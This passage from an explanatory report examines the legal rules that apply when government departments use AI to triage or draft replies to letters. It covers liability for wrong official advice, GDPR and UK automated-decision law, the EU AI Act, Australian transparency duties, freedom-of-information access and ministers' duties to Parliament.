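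American law is stricter with people who rely on wrong official advice. Charles Richmond, a retired navy welder with a disability pension, asked a navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. The office told him a rule that Congress had since changed, and later gave him an out-of-date leaflet that repeated it. He took on extra work as a school bus driver, earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. In *OPM v Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court held that he was not entitled to the money, because the US Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only if Congress has authorised them, and an official's wrong advice does not authorise a payment.

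The court worried that if officials' mistakes could bind the Treasury, officials could in effect spend money Congress had refused to give. It also feared that agencies would respond by giving the public less advice. Richmond lost out under this rule even though he had asked first, as a careful person should. The out-of-date briefs in the Department for Education's drafting tool could cause the same kind of loss to many people at once.

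Compensation without a lawsuit is often more realistic. Australia's scheme for detriment caused by defective administration lets agencies pay people who lost money because of wrong advice, but nobody has a legal right to a payment. In Britain, the Parliamentary Ombudsman can only recommend compensation. In December 2024 the government accepted the Ombudsman's finding that DWP had written too late to women about their rising pension age, but refused to pay the recommended compensation. Under any such scheme, the person must also be able to prove what the letter caused. Pintarich could cite a bank loan, but the father who missed the school appeal deadline would have to show that a better letter would have won him an appeal.

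### How much human involvement counts

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A final human approval may not always take a department's tool outside this rule, given a December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise neither firm would owe her the protections in Article 22.

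The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK, with effect from February 2026. It allows more automated decisions than before, but people must be able to find out about significant ones, comment on them, contest them and have a human intervene. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

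The experiments in which doctors missed most planted errors suggest that approval alone shouldn't count as meaningful human involvement. An official who spends one minute on a letter refusing a benefit, without opening the file, would have trouble showing that they were meaningfully involved. A department that had tested its reviewers with planted errors would have much better evidence.

The EU's AI Act instead classifies tools by their purpose. AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits counts as high-risk and is subject to duties on testing, records and human oversight. A tool intended for a high-risk use is exempt from most of these duties if it poses no significant risk and only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. The Act's preamble gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example of a narrow task. That closely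 describes triage, though the drafters probably had filing in mind rather than deciding who gets an answer.

This exemption doesn't apply to a tool that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their health or finances. A European version of DWP's Vulnerability Scanner would probably count as profiling, but the high-risk duties would apply only if it also fell within a listed use. Those duties have been delayed until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

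Australia is about to introduce a disclosure duty for computer programs that make a decision, or do something "substantially and directly related" to making one, if the decision could significantly affect someone and the program uses their personal information. Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) notes that this covers more than the GDPR's solely automated decisions. Human approval alone doesn't exempt a tool. Coverage depends on how far the person relies on the output and can override it, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, which summarises official guidance from September.

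The table applies the four rules to the Foreign Office's "No Response Required" label and to an AI-drafted reply, as if each law covered the tool.

| Rule | "No Response Required" label | AI-drafted reply |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Inside only if reviewers rely heavily on the label and getting no reply seriously affects the writer | Inside only if it contains a significant decision that the official effectively took from the model |
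| UK rules since February 2026 | Inside if reviewers barely look and getting no reply seriously affects the writer | Inside if it contains a significant decision and the official's review is a formality |
| EU AI Act | Probably outside, as narrow sorting | Outside, unless the tool also assesses eligibility for a benefit or has another listed use |
| Australian disclosure duty | Possibly inside, because failing to decide counts as a decision | Generally outside, unless the draft substantially informs a significant decision |

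The father's letter about school appeals falls outside all four. The Department for Education doesn't decide school appeals, so its reply contains no decision about his daughter, and nobody has to show that a human was meaningfully involved in writing it.

### Who can see how a message was handled

In Britain, the public can use freedom of information law to find out which AI tools a department has. Someone asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for a list of the AI tools it intended to describe in transparency records. DWP had a list but withheld it under an exemption for information it planned to publish later. On 24 September 2025, the regulator decided that the exemption did not apply (ICO, *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)*, 2025). It gave DWP 30 days to release the whole list, apart from a few items that were already public, or risk contempt of court. A plan to publish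 a record someday is therefore not a reliable ground for withholding it, though a list of tools doesn't show how a department handled a particular person's letter.

In principle, people can also request prompts and drafts, because the law covers any recorded information a department holds. In March 2025 the science department gave *New Scientist* the questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. A department can withhold some material about policy-making or candid advice if the public interest favours secrecy. But it would find it hard to argue that an instruction to write a sympathetic refusal to one person is policy-making.

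The person who wrote to the department has a stronger right, the right to a copy of their own personal data. That data probably includes a "No Response Required" label on an email from a named person, and the model's reason for it. Once the person has asked, the department normally has a month to answer, and deleting the data to avoid disclosing it is an offence. But the Foreign Office's tool deletes its data after 60 days, so they would have to ask before then.

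EU law goes further for automated decisions. In a 2025 case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to their data. Canadian applicants have had less success. They must show how Chinook affected the decision in their own case, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. One applicant lost because he had no evidence that the tool had made the officer overlook anything. Applicants who can't see the tool's notes will rarely have such evidence, but a court may still set aside a decision because its reasons don't fit the facts, as in *Mehrara*.

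From 10 December 2026, Australian government agencies and larger businesses will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use, which kinds of decisions the programs make alone and which they substantially help to make. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which enforces this duty, published its guidance on 30 September in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). A refusal or failure to decide counts as a decision under the rules, so the duty could cover a triage tool that keeps people from a significant service. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers, using AI to draft an email generally won't trigger the duty unless the output is used to make or substantially inform a significant decision.

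This duty is to inform the public about a system, not about any one letter. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) states that the duty creates no right to contest a decision or request information, and no obligation to notify anyone. Since July, the state of Western Australia has required its public bodies to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how the automation works and let people ask for a human to intervene.

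Agencies may also be slow to comply with the federal duty. In October 2025 the regulator, the OAIC, looked at 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and reported the results in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. Only four (17%) disclosed in the information they must publish that they automated decisions. For 74%, the regulator could not tell whether they did, so some may not have used their authority.

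Australia still lacks the wider framework for automated decision-making that the Robodebt commission recommended in 2023. The government consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025 and summarised the responses in August 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 it announced that the Attorney-General would lead the work (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026).

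Meanwhile, the same kind of dispute had arisen in aged care, where software set people's funding levels and assessors could not override it. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that a Senate inquiry heard of 834 requests for internal review of the software's decisions. The Senate passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgement. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes the government's eventual fix as limited to "clearly incorrect" cases. On 7 September, Chaney introduced her own bill, which would require human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, public information about automation and a fast right to review. A news article on her website, Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), reports that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its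 own safeguards.

### What ministers owe to legislators

An MP who gets a wrong answer has no right of appeal, but ministers owe Parliament more than they owe the public. Under Britain's Ministerial Code and a 1997 Commons resolution, ministers must give Parliament accurate and truthful information and correct any accidental error as soon as possible. A minister who knowingly misleads Parliament should offer to resign. Ministers should also be as open as possible, withholding information only when disclosing it would not be in the public interest.

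These rules already assume that someone other than the minister drafts the answers. If an AI draft contains a made-up figure and the minister repeats it in good faith, the minister has made an accidental error and only has to correct it. The duty to correct therefore matters more than the penalty for lying, and it depends on someone noticing the mistake. A minister whose department never checks its AI-drafted answers could, in good faith, remain unaware of errors for years.

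Ignorance has not always been an adequate defence. In 2023 the Commons Privileges Committee found that Boris Johnson had deliberately misled MPs about gatherings in Downing Street during the pandemic. He said he had relied on assurances from his advisers, but the committee considered those assurances too weak to support what he had told the House, particularly as he had been at some of the gatherings. By the same reasoning, a minister who knows a case personally shouldn't be able to blame a draft that contradicts what he knows. A minister who signs hundreds of answers on unfamiliar subjects has a much stronger case for blaming the draft.

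Corrections to written parliamentary answers are also easier to find than corrections to letters to MPs. Ministers correct written answers in the official record, where anyone who relied on the first version can see the correction. A letter to an MP is usually private, so a correction goes only to that MP.

The Bill of Rights of 1689 prevents courts from questioning what ministers say in Parliament. MPs judge whether a minister has committed a contempt, and the prime minister decides whether a minister who has broken the Ministerial Code keeps the job. A governing party can therefore protect a minister who gives empty answers if its own MPs don't object.

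The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which the government introduced in September 2025, would add criminal penalties outside Parliament. Campaigners call it the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster in which 97 people died. Police gave false accounts of the cause. As introduced, the bill would require public bodies and officials to be candid with inquiries, inquests and similar investigations. It would also create an offence for officials who intentionally or recklessly mislead the public in a seriously improper way. In January 2026 the government postponed the bill's remaining Commons stages after a dispute over how the duty should apply to the intelligence services.

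The duty of candour would have helped against officials like those who withheld legal advice from the Australian Ombudsman. It would do less about ordinary letters, since most use standard lines that the drafter believes are true. Recklessness could matter more. A manager who knew from tests that a tool often invented facts, and kept using it without a real check, would be in a weaker legal position than one who had never run a test. Parliament would need to take care that this did not discourage departments from testing.

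### Replies that decide nothing

Suppose the woman's MP forwards her letter to DWP two days after the department stops her benefit. She can challenge the decision at a tribunal, but normally she must first ask the department, within a month, to reconsider it. The department has 20 working days, or about four weeks, to answer the MP. Its reply explains the rules accurately but doesn't mention the deadline. She takes this as the final answer and gives up. She could still ask for a late reconsideration, up to 13 months after the decision, if she had a good reason for the delay, but she doesn't know that. She loses the benefit, as she would have if the letter had been a refusal, but she can't appeal against the letter because it didn't decide anything.

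Her letter to the MP may have been a valid request for reconsideration, since it disputed the decision. If so, triage had a legal consequence, because labelling the letter "general enquiry", whether an official or a model did it, sent it away from the people who could have reopened her case.

Proposals for reform mostly leave this gap in place. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* describes evidence to a Senate inquiry, including calls for reasons, a fair chance to challenge a result and a human to speak to. Like Chaney's bill, these proposals concern automated decisions, so a department could satisfy all of them and still send the woman the same letter.

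The best argument for extending rights to such replies is that people act on them. Readers can't easily tell information from a decision, and they have good reason to trust a letter from the department that runs their benefit. AI strengthens the argument because it lets departments produce plausible replies with little effort, and so send more of them without anyone understanding the case. Germany offers a precedent. Its constitution lets anyone send written requests or complaints to the competent authorities. In 1953 its Constitutional Court held that the authority must examine the substance of a petition and tell the writer how it dealt with the petition, though it need not give detailed reasons.

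The main objection is that governments receive far too many letters for tribunals to hear disputes about them. Some people would contest every reply, perhaps using a chatbot to write the challenges. A right to damages could also make letters worse, because officials who fear liability for each sentence would keep even closer to standard lines. The Supreme Court reasonably worried in *Richmond* that agencies would stop giving advice.

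A right to a second reading would require much less staff time than an appeal. A different official would read the original message and answer it without using the first draft. The Department for Education expects its tool to handle 800 replies a month and save almost 390 hours. If 5% of recipients asked for a second reading and each took 30 minutes, the readings would take 20 hours, about a twentieth of the time saved. The department would lose the whole saving only if about 780 of the 800 recipients asked.

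Human review is harder to offer for emails that a department closes without a reply, because the writers would first have to be told that no reply is coming. On the earlier assumptions, the Foreign Office's model marks 10,384 emails a month as needing no response. An automatic notice could tell each sender that the department doesn't plan to reply and explain how to ask a person to look again. If 5% asked and each check took five minutes, staff would need about 43 hours a month. If half asked, they would need about 430 hours, the work of roughly three people. Abusive senders and organised campaigns might well increase the number of requests, so the department could limit each person to one request per message.

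For letters like the one to the woman, the simplest measure would be to require departments to state in every reply whether it is a decision, whether it concerns an earlier one, and how and by when the reader can challenge the decision. This would not need a new right of review. Software could add most of this information automatically, but someone would still have to recognise that her letter was about a decision.
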